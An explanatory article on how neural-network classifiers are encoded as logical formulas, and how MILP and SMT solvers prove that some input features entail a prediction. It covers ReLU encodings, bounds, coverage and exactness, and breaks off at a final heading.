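# How logical entailment guarantees what a neural network will predict, and how explanations are built on it

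## What does it mean for a prediction to follow logically from an input?

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function. For many kinds of networks, one can write that function as a logical formula, and a program can then prove statements about it, such as that every input with certain features receives a certain class. Logic-based explanation, a branch of explainable AI, uses such proofs to explain a prediction with a short list of facts about the input that guarantee the prediction, whatever the rest of the input looks like. Better-known tools such as LIME and Anchors estimate from samples which features matter, and they prove nothing about inputs they did not sample.

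"Force" here means what logicians call entailment, or logical consequence. Its modern definition goes back to a 1936 paper by Alfred Tarski. Applying it to a neural network requires a few terms from machine learning and logic.

### Classifiers and ReLU networks

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values describing something and returns one of a finite number of classes. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) gives every feature a lower and an upper bound, such as 0.5 and 2.1 metres for a person's height. The feature space is the set of all combinations of values within the bounds, and an instance is a single point in it. The function must be total, meaning that it assigns a class to every point, including points that describe no real person, such as an adult half a metre tall. *A Formal Framework for the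 Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) includes this condition in its definition.

A feedforward neural network computes its class in layers. The input values enter at one end, and each layer of units, or neurons, works only on the outputs of the layer before. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant of its own, the bias. A neuron in one of the middle layers, which are known as hidden layers, then applies an activation function. In the networks that matter here this is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which returns t if t is positive and zero otherwise. So a hidden neuron with inputs a₁, …, aₙ outputs

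max(0, w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b).

Training sets the weights w and biases b, which are then fixed. The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Ties are handled by convention, and Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, assumes there are none. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, but softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so anyone who wants only the predicted class can leave it out.

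A network small enough to work by hand has two features, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose class A's score is h₁ + 0.5 and class B's score is 2h₂. For the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, the hidden neurons output h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0, so A scores 2, B scores 0, and the network predicts A.

The fact x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee that the network predicts A. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ is anywhere from 0 to 1, h₁ is 2 − x₂, which is at least 1, and h₂ is 0 because x₂ − x₁ is never positive. A therefore scores at least 1.5 and B scores 0. The fact x₂ = 0.5 does not guarantee A, because when x₁ = 0, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. This arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs, but nobody can do it by eye for a network with a hundred neurons, so the argument has to be written in a language that a program can process.

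### Formulas and the assignments that satisfy them

That language is linear real arithmetic. Its smallest statements are inequalities between a weighted sum of variables and a constant, such as 2.5x₁ + 3.1x₂ ≥ 6, where the variables stand for real numbers. An equation is shorthand for two inequalities. Larger formulas join smaller ones with ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"). Formulas cannot contain products of variables such as x₁x₂, and the fragment used for networks also excludes the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

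Carvalho and colleagues use this formula as their running example:

(2.5x₁ + 3.1x₂ ≥ 6) ∧ (x₁ = 1 ∨ x₁ = 2) ∧ (x₁ = 2 → x₂ ≤ 1.1)

An assignment gives each variable a real number, and it satisfies the formula if the formula is true for those numbers. For example, the assignment x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.05 satisfies the formula because the weighted sum is 8.255, x₁ is one of the two permitted values, and x₂ is below 1.1. The assignment x₁ = 2.3, x₂ = 1 does not satisfy the formula. Its weighted sum of 8.85 meets the first condition, but it fails the second because x₁ is neither 1 nor 2.

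A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment satisfies it, as with the formula above. The formula (x₁ ≥ 2) ∧ (x₁ < 1) is unsatisfiable because no number is both at least 2 and below 1.

A ReLU network can be encoded without breaking the ban on products, because its weights are constants by the time anyone writes the formula, and a ReLU follows one linear rule above zero and another below. With the ban in place, a program can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable. Albarghouthi explains that this problem is NP-complete for linear real arithmetic, which means that every known method can take exponential time on the worst cases, though good solvers handle many large formulas in practice. If polynomials are allowed, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. If functions like the cosine are added, no algorithm can decide every formula. The difficulty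 of these richer languages is another reason to leave out softmax, which is built from exponentials.

### Entailment

A formula F entails a formula G, written F ⊨ G, when every assignment that satisfies F also satisfies G. An example, again from Carvalho and colleagues:

F: x₁ = 2 ∧ x₂ ≥ 1
G: (2.5x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5) ∧ (x₁ = 1 ∨ x₁ = 2)

Under any assignment that satisfies F, 2.5x₁ is 5 and x₂ is at least 1, so the sum is at least 6 and the first half of G holds. The second half holds because x₁ is 2. Hence F ⊨ G. If F is weakened to x₁ = 2 alone, it no longer entails G. The assignment x₁ = 2, x₂ = −1 is a counterexample, because it satisfies the weakened F but makes the sum 4 and G false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes this approach as taking validity to be the absence of a counterexample, and people who work on neural networks tend to think of it the same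 way.

The symbols ⊨ and → are easy to confuse because English uses "implies" for both. The arrow is part of a formula, which is true or false under each single assignment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. So x₁ = 2 → x₂ ≤ 1.1 is true under x₁ = 2.3, x₂ = 1, because x₁ is not 2, and false under x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3. Entailment is a relation between two formulas that depends on all assignments. F ⊨ G holds exactly when the formula F → G is true under every assignment. Here x₁ = 2 does not entail x₂ ≤ 1.1, because the second assignment makes the arrow formula false, even though many others make it true.

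Entailment also differs from derivation, which is written F ⊢ G, with a single bar. A derivation is a finite series of steps from F to G, each permitted by a rule, whereas entailment is defined only in terms of truth. The two relations agree for first-order logic, the general system to which these formulas belong. Good rules derive only what the premises entail (soundness), and Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a suitable set of rules derives everything they entail (completeness). The distinction still matters for explanations because a user wants to know what is true of a network over all inputs, and a solver can establish this by any sound search.

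In the phrase "every assignment", only the values of the variables change. Arithmetic symbols such as + and < keep their usual meaning over the real numbers. General logic lets these symbols mean anything, but their unusual meanings are irrelevant to reasoning about a neural network. For example, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula x < y ∧ ¬(x < y + 0), which is satisfiable if "+" can stand for some other operation but unsatisfiable if it means addition.

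### How a solver can check infinitely many inputs

The definition of entailment speaks of every assignment, and there are infinitely many. Trying them one by one will never finish. Sampling may turn up a counterexample, but a million samples without one leave the question open. The way out is to restate the question:

F ⊨ G means that no assignment makes F true and G false. G is false exactly when ¬G is true, so F ⊨ G holds exactly when no assignment satisfies F ∧ ¬G.

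F ⊨ G holds exactly when F ∧ ¬G is unsatisfiable. A program can therefore prove an entailment by searching for a counterexample and establishing that none exists.

This helps because the search for a counterexample splits into finitely many cases, each of which covers infinitely many assignments. In the example above, ¬G means that either 2.5x₁ + x₂ < 5, or x₁ is neither 1 nor 2. F requires x₁ = 2, so the inequality in the first case becomes x₂ < 0, which contradicts F's other requirement, x₂ ≥ 1. The second case contradicts x₁ = 2. F ∧ ¬G is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves the entailment for every x₂ ≥ 1 without testing individual values. Larger formulas work the same way. A formula contains finitely many inequalities, so there are finitely many combinations of which are true and which are false. Each combination is a system of linear inequalities that a standard algorithm can solve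 or show to have no solution. The number of combinations can be a problem, though, because each additional inequality may double it.

Two kinds of general-purpose program can check whether F ∧ ¬G is satisfiable. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether some assignment satisfies a logical combination of constraints when a background theory, such as real arithmetic, fixes what the symbols mean. A MILP solver (for "mixed-integer linear programming") finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a MILP problem with nothing to maximise or minimise is a satisfiability problem. The whole-number variables, restricted to 0 and 1, record which case the solver is in. If either kind of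 solver finds that the formula is satisfiable, it can return the assignment it found, which gives the user a concrete counterexample.

### Extra premises and contradictory premises

Adding premises never destroys an entailment. If F ⊨ G, then F ∧ H ⊨ G for any formula H, because an assignment that satisfies F ∧ H also satisfies F, and therefore G. Logicians call this monotonicity, or weakening. So if two facts about an input entail a network's prediction, no third fact about that input can overturn it. The third fact may narrow the set of inputs that fit the description, but the network makes the same prediction for all of them. Everyday reasoning from evidence is not monotonic in this way. A doctor who suspects flu from a headache and a sneeze may drop the idea when a test comes back negative.

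The other property is that contradictory premises entail everything. The formula (x₁ ≥ 2) ∧ (x₁ < 1) entails both x₂ = 7 and x₂ ≠ 7, since a counterexample to either would have to satisfy the premises and nothing does. If someone describes a person 3 metres tall to a network whose feature space stops at 2.1 metres, the premises contradict each other, and a solver will confirm that they entail any class the user asks about. These answers are correct but useless. A proof of entailment is therefore informative about a prediction only if at least one input satisfies the premises. Premises that describe a real instance from inside the feature space meet this condition, because that instance satisfies them.

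### The flu example

Carvalho and colleagues give the example of a patient with the features {sneeze = True, weight = 70 kg, headache = True, age = 40 years}, for whom the network predicts flu. They write that a possible explanation is {sneeze = True, headache = True}. Sneezing and headache are fixed, while weight and age can take any values within their bounds.

Under the definitions above, this is a strong claim because it covers the 70-kilogram patient of 40 and every other combination of weight and age in the feature space, provided the person sneezes and has a headache. It would be false if the network put even one person with both symptoms, such as a nine-year-old weighing 30 kilograms, in another class. The claim is about what the network predicts, not what illness the patient has. If the premises of a valid argument are true, so is its conclusion, but the premises here describe only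 a function and two of its inputs. The entailment may therefore hold even when the network's prediction is wrong and the patient has hay fever.

To test the claim, we write one formula that describes the network and its feature space, and another that is true exactly when flu gets the highest score. We then check whether the first formula, together with sneeze = True and headache = True, entails the second.

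## How is a trained network turned into a formula?

Most of a ReLU network is already linear arithmetic and goes into a formula as it stands. The exception is the ReLU itself. Take a network with three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and two classes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁)
o₁ = 2h₁
o₂ = h₂ + 0.5

Here o₁ and o₂ are the scores of classes 1 and 2. For the instance (1, 1, 0), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0, so o₁ is 3 and o₂ is 0.5, and the network predicts class 1.

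The formula C, which is x₁ = 1 ∧ x₂ = 1 ∧ x₃ = 0, represents the instance. A second formula, F, describes the feature space and the network. For the feature space, F needs only 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and the same for x₂ and x₃. The two score lines are linear equations, so F can contain them unchanged. The two lines with a max still have to be translated.

The formula needs an "either … or" because linear constraints joined by "and" cannot express a max. If two points satisfy such constraints, the point halfway between them does too. A ReLU turns −1 into 0 and 1 into 1, so the constraints would also have to allow an input of 0 with an output of 0.5, but a ReLU turns 0 into 0. MILP solvers express the "either … or" with a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1. Work on explanations mostly uses one of two encodings built on this idea. Below, t₁ stands for x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and t₂ for x₃ − x₁, the inputs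 to the two ReLUs.

### Encoding a ReLU with implications

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, give every hidden neuron a binary variable z and a slack variable s, which holds whatever the ReLU cuts off. For h₁ the constraints are:

t₁ = h₁ − s₁
h₁ ≥ 0 and s₁ ≥ 0
z₁ = 1 → h₁ ≤ 0
z₁ = 0 → s₁ ≤ 0

The equation splits t₁ into a positive part, h₁, and a negative part, s₁. For the instance (1, 1, 0), t₁ is 1.5, so h₁ should be 1.5 and s₁ should be 0. But h₁ = 2.5 and s₁ = 1 also satisfy the equation, as does any other pair with the same difference. The implications rule out these other pairs by forcing either h₁ or s₁ to be 0. If z₁ = 1, h₁ must be 0 and t₁ equals −s₁, so t₁ cannot be positive. If z₁ = 0, s₁ must be 0 and h₁ equals t₁, so t₁ cannot be negative. In both cases, h₁ equals max(0, t₁), which is the output of the ReLU.

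Fischetti and Jo considered two other ways to remove the freedom. Requiring h₁ · s₁ = 0 would work, but it multiplies two variables. Minimizing h₁ + s₁ would fail because it would also steer the solver towards inputs for which t₁ is close to zero, and the formula would no longer describe the network.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva brought this encoding into explainable AI in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). They liked that MILP solvers accept the implications directly, so the user doesn't have to work out good bounds for each neuron. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) still uses the encoding.

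### Encoding a ReLU with bounds

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wanted to know whether a slight change to an image could change its class. Their encoding has no slack variable and no implications. It uses a lower and an upper bound on t, together with a binary variable, here called a, that is 1 when the neuron is active. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, t₁ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The constraints for h₁, and what each becomes in the two cases, are:

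| Constraint | If a₁ = 0 | If a₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ ≤ t₁ + 0.5(1 − a₁) | h₁ ≤ t₁ + 0.5 | h₁ ≤ t₁ |
| h₁ ≥ t₁ | h₁ ≥ t₁ | h₁ ≥ t₁ |
| h₁ ≤ 1.5a₁ | h₁ ≤ 0 | h₁ ≤ 1.5 |
| h₁ ≥ 0 | h₁ ≥ 0 | h₁ ≥ 0 |

When a₁ = 0, the last two rows make h₁ equal to 0. The second row then requires t₁ ≤ 0, so only inputs that switch the neuron off are allowed. The first row requires t₁ ≥ −0.5, which is true everywhere in the feature space. When a₁ = 1, the first two rows make h₁ equal to t₁, and the last row requires t₁ ≥ 0. The third row is true everywhere because t₁ never exceeds 1.5. The bounds −0.5 and 1.5 ensure that the row not needed in each case has no effect.

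For h₂, t₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the constraints are:

h₂ ≤ x₃ − x₁ + (1 − a₂)
h₂ ≥ x₃ − x₁
h₂ ≤ a₂
h₂ ≥ 0

Setting a₂ = 0 gives h₂ = 0 and requires x₃ ≤ x₁. The top line then becomes x₃ − x₁ ≥ −1, which holds for every input. Setting a₂ = 1 gives h₂ = x₃ − x₁ and requires x₃ ≥ x₁, while h₂ ≤ 1 holds for every input. At the instance (1, 1, 0), t₁ is 1.5 and t₂ is −1, so a₁ must be 1 and a₂ must be 0.

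An input thus determines every other variable in the formula, except that when t is exactly zero, the binary variable can take either value. The neuron outputs 0 in both cases. Fischetti and Jo point out this exception for their own encoding, and it applies here too.

Each combination of a₁ and a₂ defines a region of the feature space where the whole network is linear. All four of this network's regions contain real inputs. A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations, so the solver's work can grow quickly as neurons are added.

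### Where the bounds come from

The bounds for a neuron in the first hidden layer can be found with simple arithmetic. The value t₂ = x₃ − x₁ is largest when x₃ is at its upper bound and x₁, which has a negative weight, is at its lower bound, so the maximum is 1 − 0 = 1. The reverse choice gives the minimum, 0 − 1 = −1. This method is called interval arithmetic, and it is exact in the first layer because the features vary independently.

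In deeper layers, interval arithmetic overestimates the range of values a neuron can take. Suppose a neuron in a second hidden layer added h₁ and h₂. Since h₁ can reach 1.5 and h₂ can reach 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.5. But h₁ reaches 1.5 only when x₁ is 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 0, so the sum can't reach 2.5, and its true maximum is 1.5. Overestimates carry over from each layer to the next. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) observe in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

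Loose bounds are still correct, but they make solving slower. With −10 and 10 in place of −0.5 and 1.5, the constraints for h₁ still allow only h₁ = 0 or h₁ = t₁. However, a MILP solver usually starts by letting the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and splits it into cases only where the result is too imprecise to settle the question. If t₁ is 0, the neuron outputs 0, but the fractional version of the problem allows an output of up to 0.375 with the tight bounds and up to 5 with the loose ones. The loose version will therefore probably need many more splits.

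Some earlier verifiers used a single number M for both bounds, −M and M. When Tjeng and colleagues made the same simplification in their own verifier, the average time to check one image of a handwritten digit rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

Tighter bounds are therefore worth some effort. Fischetti and Jo go through the network layer by layer and use the MILP solver to maximise h and s for each neuron, leaving out the later layers. They tested this by altering images of digits to make a network misread them. For their hardest network, with 70 hidden neurons, the solver finished 67% of the problems within five minutes with the improved bounds and 7% without them.

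A method that needs less computation lets the binary variables take fractional values while computing the bounds, so each bound requires only an ordinary linear program. Plate and colleagues tested it on 1,080 networks, where the solver had to find the input with the lowest output. Compared with interval arithmetic, the method roughly halved the gap between upper and lower bounds and cut solving times to 57% on average, counting only the problems that the solver finished with both methods.

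Often only the sign of a bound matters. If t can never be positive, the neuron always outputs 0, and if t can never be negative, it always outputs t. Such a neuron is stable, and one equation replaces all its constraints and its binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use a slower method only for neurons where the sign of t is still undetermined. Fixing features makes more neurons stable. For example, once x₁ is fixed at 1, x₃ − x₁ cannot be positive, so h₂ is 0 and a₂ is no longer needed. Gomes and colleagues use this to simplify the formula again each time they test whether an explanation needs a particular feature.

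### What a wrong bound does

A bound that is too tight is a much more serious mistake than a loose one, because it excludes valid inputs from the solver's search. Suppose the bounds come from the training data, in which x₃ − x₁ never exceeds 0.4, so the constraint is written as h₂ ≤ 0.4a₂. The input (0, 1, 1) is in the feature space and needs h₂ = 1, but the constraint allows at most 0.4 when a₂ = 1 and only 0 when a₂ = 0. No assignment satisfies the formula for this input.

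The wrong bound can make the solver "prove" a false claim. For example, x₂ = 1 does not guarantee class 1, because the input (0, 1, 1) gives class 1 a score of 1 and class 2 a score of 1.5. But with the wrong bound, o₂ never exceeds 0.9, while x₂ = 1 keeps o₁ at 1 or more, so the solver finds no counterexample and reports that the entailment holds. Its answer gives the user no sign of the error, because its reasoning is correct for the formula it was given, which does not match the trained network.

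For the same reason, care is needed when a solver runs out of time while computing an upper bound on t. The largest value of t it has found so far may be too low to serve as the bound. The solver also has a proven ceiling that t cannot exceed. This ceiling is safe, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can stop the solver at any moment and use it. Bounds also hold only for a given feature space, so anyone who later widens the range of a feature has to compute them again.

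### The predicted class and its negation

The last formula, E, is true when the predicted class has the highest score. For the instance (1, 1, 0), E is o₁ > o₂. A solver that searches for a counterexample needs the negation ¬E, which here is o₁ ≤ o₂.

More classes complicate the negation. If the network predicts class i, then E says that oᵢ is greater than every other score, and ¬E says that at least one rival j has oᵢ ≤ oⱼ. This is a chain of "or"s, whereas a MILP solver expects a list of constraints that must all hold. Carvalho and colleagues solve the problem with one more binary variable, qⱼ, for each rival:

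oᵢ − oⱼ ≤ (uᵢ − lⱼ)(1 − qⱼ) for every rival j
the sum of all the qⱼ ≥ 1

Here uᵢ is an upper bound on the predicted class's score and lⱼ is a lower bound on the rival's. If qⱼ = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so rival j must match or exceed the predicted class's score. If qⱼ = 0, the constraint only limits the difference between the scores to its largest possible value, so it always holds. The sum ensures that at least one rival matches or exceeds the predicted class's score. Tjeng and colleagues had no such constraints, so Carvalho and colleagues added them and proved that they express ¬E correctly. In the version with implications, qⱼ = 1 → oᵢ ≤ oⱼ has the same effect. A digit classifier with ten classes needs nine q variables. In the two-class example, the only rival must have q₂ = 1, which leaves o₁ ≤ o₂.

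E can leave out softmax because softmax keeps the scores in the same order. Softmax would matter for proving that a class always receives a probability of at least 90%. With more than two classes, that claim involves a sum of exponentials, which linear arithmetic cannot express.

The convention for ties can change the answer. Suppose x₂ = 0.75, x₃ = 0 and x₁ is free. Then o₁ is 2x₁ + 0.5 and o₂ is 0.5, so class 1 wins except at x₁ = 0, where the scores are equal. Carvalho and colleagues count the tie as a counterexample, so the two facts do not entail class 1. Tjeng and colleagues require a counterexample to give another class a strictly higher score, as does *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026). Under that convention there is no counterexample, so the two facts do entail class 1. Carvalho and colleagues'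 rule seems the better default, because its proofs hold however the software breaks ties. The other rule is safe only if the software always breaks ties in favour of the class in question.

### Features that must be whole numbers

Some features, such as a patient's number of previous operations, take only whole-number values. Programmers commonly rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 before training, and the formula can then easily treat such a feature as continuous. Carvalho and colleagues rescaled only the continuous features because they worried that treating integer features as continuous could compromise the guarantee of correctness.

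Allowing a value such as 2.5 operations adds inputs to the feature space and removes none, so anything a solver proves about every input in this larger space also holds for real patients. The explanation may be longer than necessary, however, because the solver can return a patient with 2.5 operations as a counterexample and so keep a feature that no real patient makes necessary. MILP solvers can handle integer variables, so declaring the feature as an integer avoids the problem, though it may make solving slower.

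### Which encoding is faster?

Both encodings describe the same function, so the choice should affect only speed. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) makes this point about equivalent ReLU encodings in general. The encoding with bounds is smaller because it uses one fewer slack variable and one fewer constraint per hidden neuron. By the formulas that Carvalho and colleagues derive, for a network with 9 features, 40 hidden neurons and 2 classes, the encoding with implications needs 91 real variables and 213 constraints, while the encoding with bounds needs 51 and 173. Both need 41 binary variables, which make these problems hard to solve.

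Carvalho and colleagues compared the two on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features. For each dataset they trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, built each encoding ten times, including the search for bounds, and then computed an explanation for every instance. These are the average times in seconds for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Building, implications | Building, bounds | Explaining, implications | Explaining, bounds |
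|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart-statlog | 3.76 | 3.06 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| voting | 3.62 | 3.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| backache | 5.04 | 4.78 | 11.44 | 11.39 |
| spect | 4.81 | 5.74 | 2.64 | 3.21 |

The encoding with bounds was faster to build on 11 of the 12 datasets, by up to 18% (on heart-statlog). On spect, it took about 19% longer. The encoding with implications had the lower average explanation time on seven datasets, but the differences were small compared with the variation between instances.

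Carvalho and colleagues had expected the smaller encoding to speed up explanations too, and they call the result surprising. A likely reason is that solvers can internally convert the implications into inequalities with bounds, as Fischetti and Jo mention, so the solver may be working on nearly the same problem in both cases.

They also report a gain of up to 16% in overall time, again on heart-statlog. That figure matches the time to build the encoding plus the average time for one explanation. But each network needs only one encoding, which can be used for any number of explanations. The saving on heart-statlog is 0.7 seconds, less than the time for two explanations, so it hardly matters to anyone explaining hundreds of predictions.

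A further test on the voting dataset varied network size. With a single hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, the encoding with bounds produced explanations about 8% to 41% faster. With two hidden layers of 10 to 40 neurons each, the advantage disappeared. All of these networks are tiny, and the experiments used only one solver, CPLEX, so the results are weak evidence about which encoding would be faster on a large network.

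Using an SMT solver avoids the choice. The solver's input language has an "if … then … else" expression, which Kolárik and colleagues use to write a ReLU directly: if t₁ > 0 then t₁, else 0. This encoding needs no bounds, so there is no risk of getting them wrong.

### Networks that need approximation

The same methods cover more than plain ReLU layers. Tjeng and colleagues list convolutions, average pooling, the shortcut connections of residual networks and, after training, batch normalisation as linear operations. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, is piecewise linear, and one binary variable for each of those numbers is enough to encode it exactly.

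Sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions, are smooth curves built from exponentials, and no finite number of straight pieces reproduces them exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm able to verify every network with these activations exists if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding statements in real arithmetic with exponentials. Whether there is one remains an open problem. The attention layers of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, apply softmax in the middle of the network and multiply computed values by one another. Such functions are usually handled by enclosing the curve between straight lines. The formula then allows every output the network can produce and some that it cannot, so a proof still holds, but a counterexample may rely on an output the network cannot produce.

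## Why does entailment guarantee the network's output?

When a solver proves C ∧ F ⊨ E, it shows that every assignment of numbers to the variables that makes C and F true also makes E true. This is a result about formulas, whereas the trained network is a program that multiplies and adds. For the result to apply to the network, the values the network computes on any input must satisfy F. The guarantee still holds if F is also satisfied by assignments that the network never produces.

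### The guarantee and its proof

N(x) denotes the scores that the network computes for an input x. The encoding F has coverage if, for every x in the feature space, some assignment satisfies F with x as its inputs and N(x) as its scores. The other variables, such as h₁ and a₁, may take any values that satisfy F along with these inputs and scores. Coverage therefore means that F never rules out the scores that the network actually computes.

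The guarantee is as follows. If F has coverage and C ∧ F ⊨ E, then the network gives the predicted class to every input in the feature space that agrees with C. The proof takes five steps:

1. Take any input x in the feature space that agrees with C.
2. By coverage, some assignment satisfies F with x as its inputs and N(x) as its scores. Call it A.
3. C mentions only input variables, and x agrees with C, so A satisfies C as well.
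4. A therefore satisfies C ∧ F. Since C ∧ F ⊨ E, A also satisfies E.
5. E mentions only scores, and the scores in A are the network's own. So the predicted class has the highest score in N(x).

The first step works for any x we could have taken, so the conclusion holds for all of them, including inputs nobody has run the network on. The proof also doesn't rely on ReLUs or layers, so it works for any classifier that we can write as a formula with coverage. It does depend on the feature space, so *Slice and Explain* (2026) guarantees the same prediction only "over the defined bounds".

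### Why the encodings have coverage

We can show that the encoding with bounds has coverage by building an assignment from the values the network computes on x. Let each h be the neuron's actual output, and let a be 1 if the neuron's input t is positive and 0 otherwise. By the two cases in the previous section's table, these values satisfy all four constraints as long as t lies within its bounds. The bounds must therefore hold over the whole feature space, as Carvalho and colleagues stress. Each neuron uses the outputs recorded for the previous layer, so the values for all the neurons fit together into a single assignment.

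In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) prove the same thing in a very different language, Łukasiewicz logic, where a formula can have any truth value from 0 to 1. They rescale the hidden neurons so that their outputs stay in that range, write a small set of formulas for each neuron, and add linking formulas that make one neuron's output equal to the next one's input. Their theorem has two parts. The first, coverage, is that every input extends to an assignment that satisfies all the formulas. The second, which they prove layer by layer, is that every satisfying assignment gives the network's true output.

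### When a failed entailment gives a real counterexample

The other part is exactness, which means that every assignment that satisfies F has the network's true scores for its inputs. The proof of the guarantee doesn't use this property, but the property matters when the entailment fails and the solver returns an assignment that satisfies C ∧ F ∧ ¬E.

The input values in that assignment agree with C, and they lie in the feature space because F contains the bounds on the features. If F is exact, the scores in the assignment equal the network's scores for that input, and ¬E means that some rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one. The input is then a real counterexample, or a tie, which Carvalho and colleagues also count as a counterexample. So for an encoding with both coverage and exactness, the entailment holds if and only if the network gives the predicted class to every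 input that agrees with C.

The ReLU encodings are exact because the inputs determine every later value. The inputs determine t for each neuron in the first hidden layer, the constraints force h to equal max(0, t), and these values of h determine t for the next layer. The same reasoning applies to each layer up to the scores.

Removing even one binary variable makes the formula inexact because h and s can then both grow by the same amount, as Fischetti and Jo point out. In the example network, h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁). For the input (1, 0, 0), the network computes h₂ = 0 and scores of 1 and 0.5, so it predicts class 1. If the formula requires only that x₃ − x₁ = h₂ − s₂ with both variables at least zero, it also allows h₂ = 1 and s₂ = 2, which raise the score of class 2 to 1.5. A solver could then return (1, 0, 0) as a counterexample to the claim that x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1, even though the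 claim is true and running the network on that input gives class 1.

The weakened formula still has coverage, because the true values of h₂ and s₂ satisfy it too. Anything a solver proves from it is therefore true of the network, but the solver can prove very little. The formula sets no upper bound on h₂, so it doesn't entail class 1 even for the complete instance (1, 1, 0).

### A neuron whose input is exactly zero

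The full encoding still does not determine the value of the binary variable when a neuron's input is exactly zero. In the example network, this happens to a₂ whenever x₁ = x₃. If k neurons receive zero at once, the network's input has 2ᵏ possible assignments of these binary variables.

Both conditions still hold when an input has several assignments. Coverage requires at least one assignment per input. Exactness concerns the scores, which are the same in all of the assignments because the neuron outputs 0 either way. E mentions only the scores, so it has the same truth value in all of these assignments.

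### Encodings that allow too much or too little

An encoding that has coverage but isn't exact is an over-approximation. People use one when exactness is impossible, as with the sigmoid, or would take too much computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that contains it. An encoding that is exact but lacks coverage is an under-approximation. Every assignment matches something the network really does, but some of its behaviour is missing. The table shows what the solver's two answers mean for each kind of encoding.

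| Encoding | Proved: no assignment satisfies C ∧ F ∧ ¬E | Not proved: some assignment satisfies C ∧ F ∧ ¬E |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with coverage | Every input that agrees with C gets the class | The assignment contains a real counterexample |
| Over-approximation | Every input that agrees with C gets the class | Undecided, because the counterexample may be spurious |
| Under-approximation | Undecided, because a counterexample may be among the behaviour that F omits | The assignment contains a real counterexample |

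A solver may also run out of time, and then it has shown nothing in either direction.

With an over-approximation, any counterexample the solver returns is worth checking by running the network on it. If the network gives a different class, the counterexample is real and the prediction is not guaranteed. If the network gives the predicted class, we still don't know whether the prediction is guaranteed, because some other input may be a counterexample.

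Tjeng and colleagues report figures for all three situations on one network that reads handwritten digits. For each test image, they checked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could lead to a wrong answer. (C is then a list of inequalities instead of equations, which makes no difference to the proof.) A gradient-based attack found such a change for 4.11% of the images. It acts as an under-approximation because it considers only the changes it tries. A method based on an over-approximation could not rule out a wrong answer for 5.82%. The exact encoding settled every case and showed that a wrong answer was possible for 4.38%. So the attack missed a real counterexample for 0.27% of the images, and the over-approximation failed to prove a true guarantee for 1.44%.

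Rounding can easily break coverage. Albarghouthi gives an over-approximation of the sigmoid that allows any output above 0.5 and up to 0.73 for an input above 0 and up to 1. But the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.731, so the printed formula excludes the true output for inputs between roughly 0.995 and 1, and a proof that relies on it could be wrong. The figures are only meant to illustrate the method, and rounding the upper limit up to 0.74 fixes the error. Lower limits have to be rounded down for the same reason.

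Some encodings have neither property. As Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME*, researchers have computed explanations for complex models from simpler surrogate models, and the guarantee may not hold for the original model. A surrogate can allow outputs that the network never produces and rule out outputs that it does produce, so neither answer from the solver proves anything about the network.

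These properties are usually called soundness and completeness, but the terms have more than one definition. Albarghouthi calls an encoding sound if it has coverage and complete if it is exact. A verifier is usually called sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Coverage makes a verifier sound in this sense, as long as the solver is correct. Completeness requires exactness and enough computing time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. By that definition, a tool that over-approximates and reports every satisfying assignment as a counterexample is unsound, even if all its proofs are valid.

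### When the premises could contradict each other

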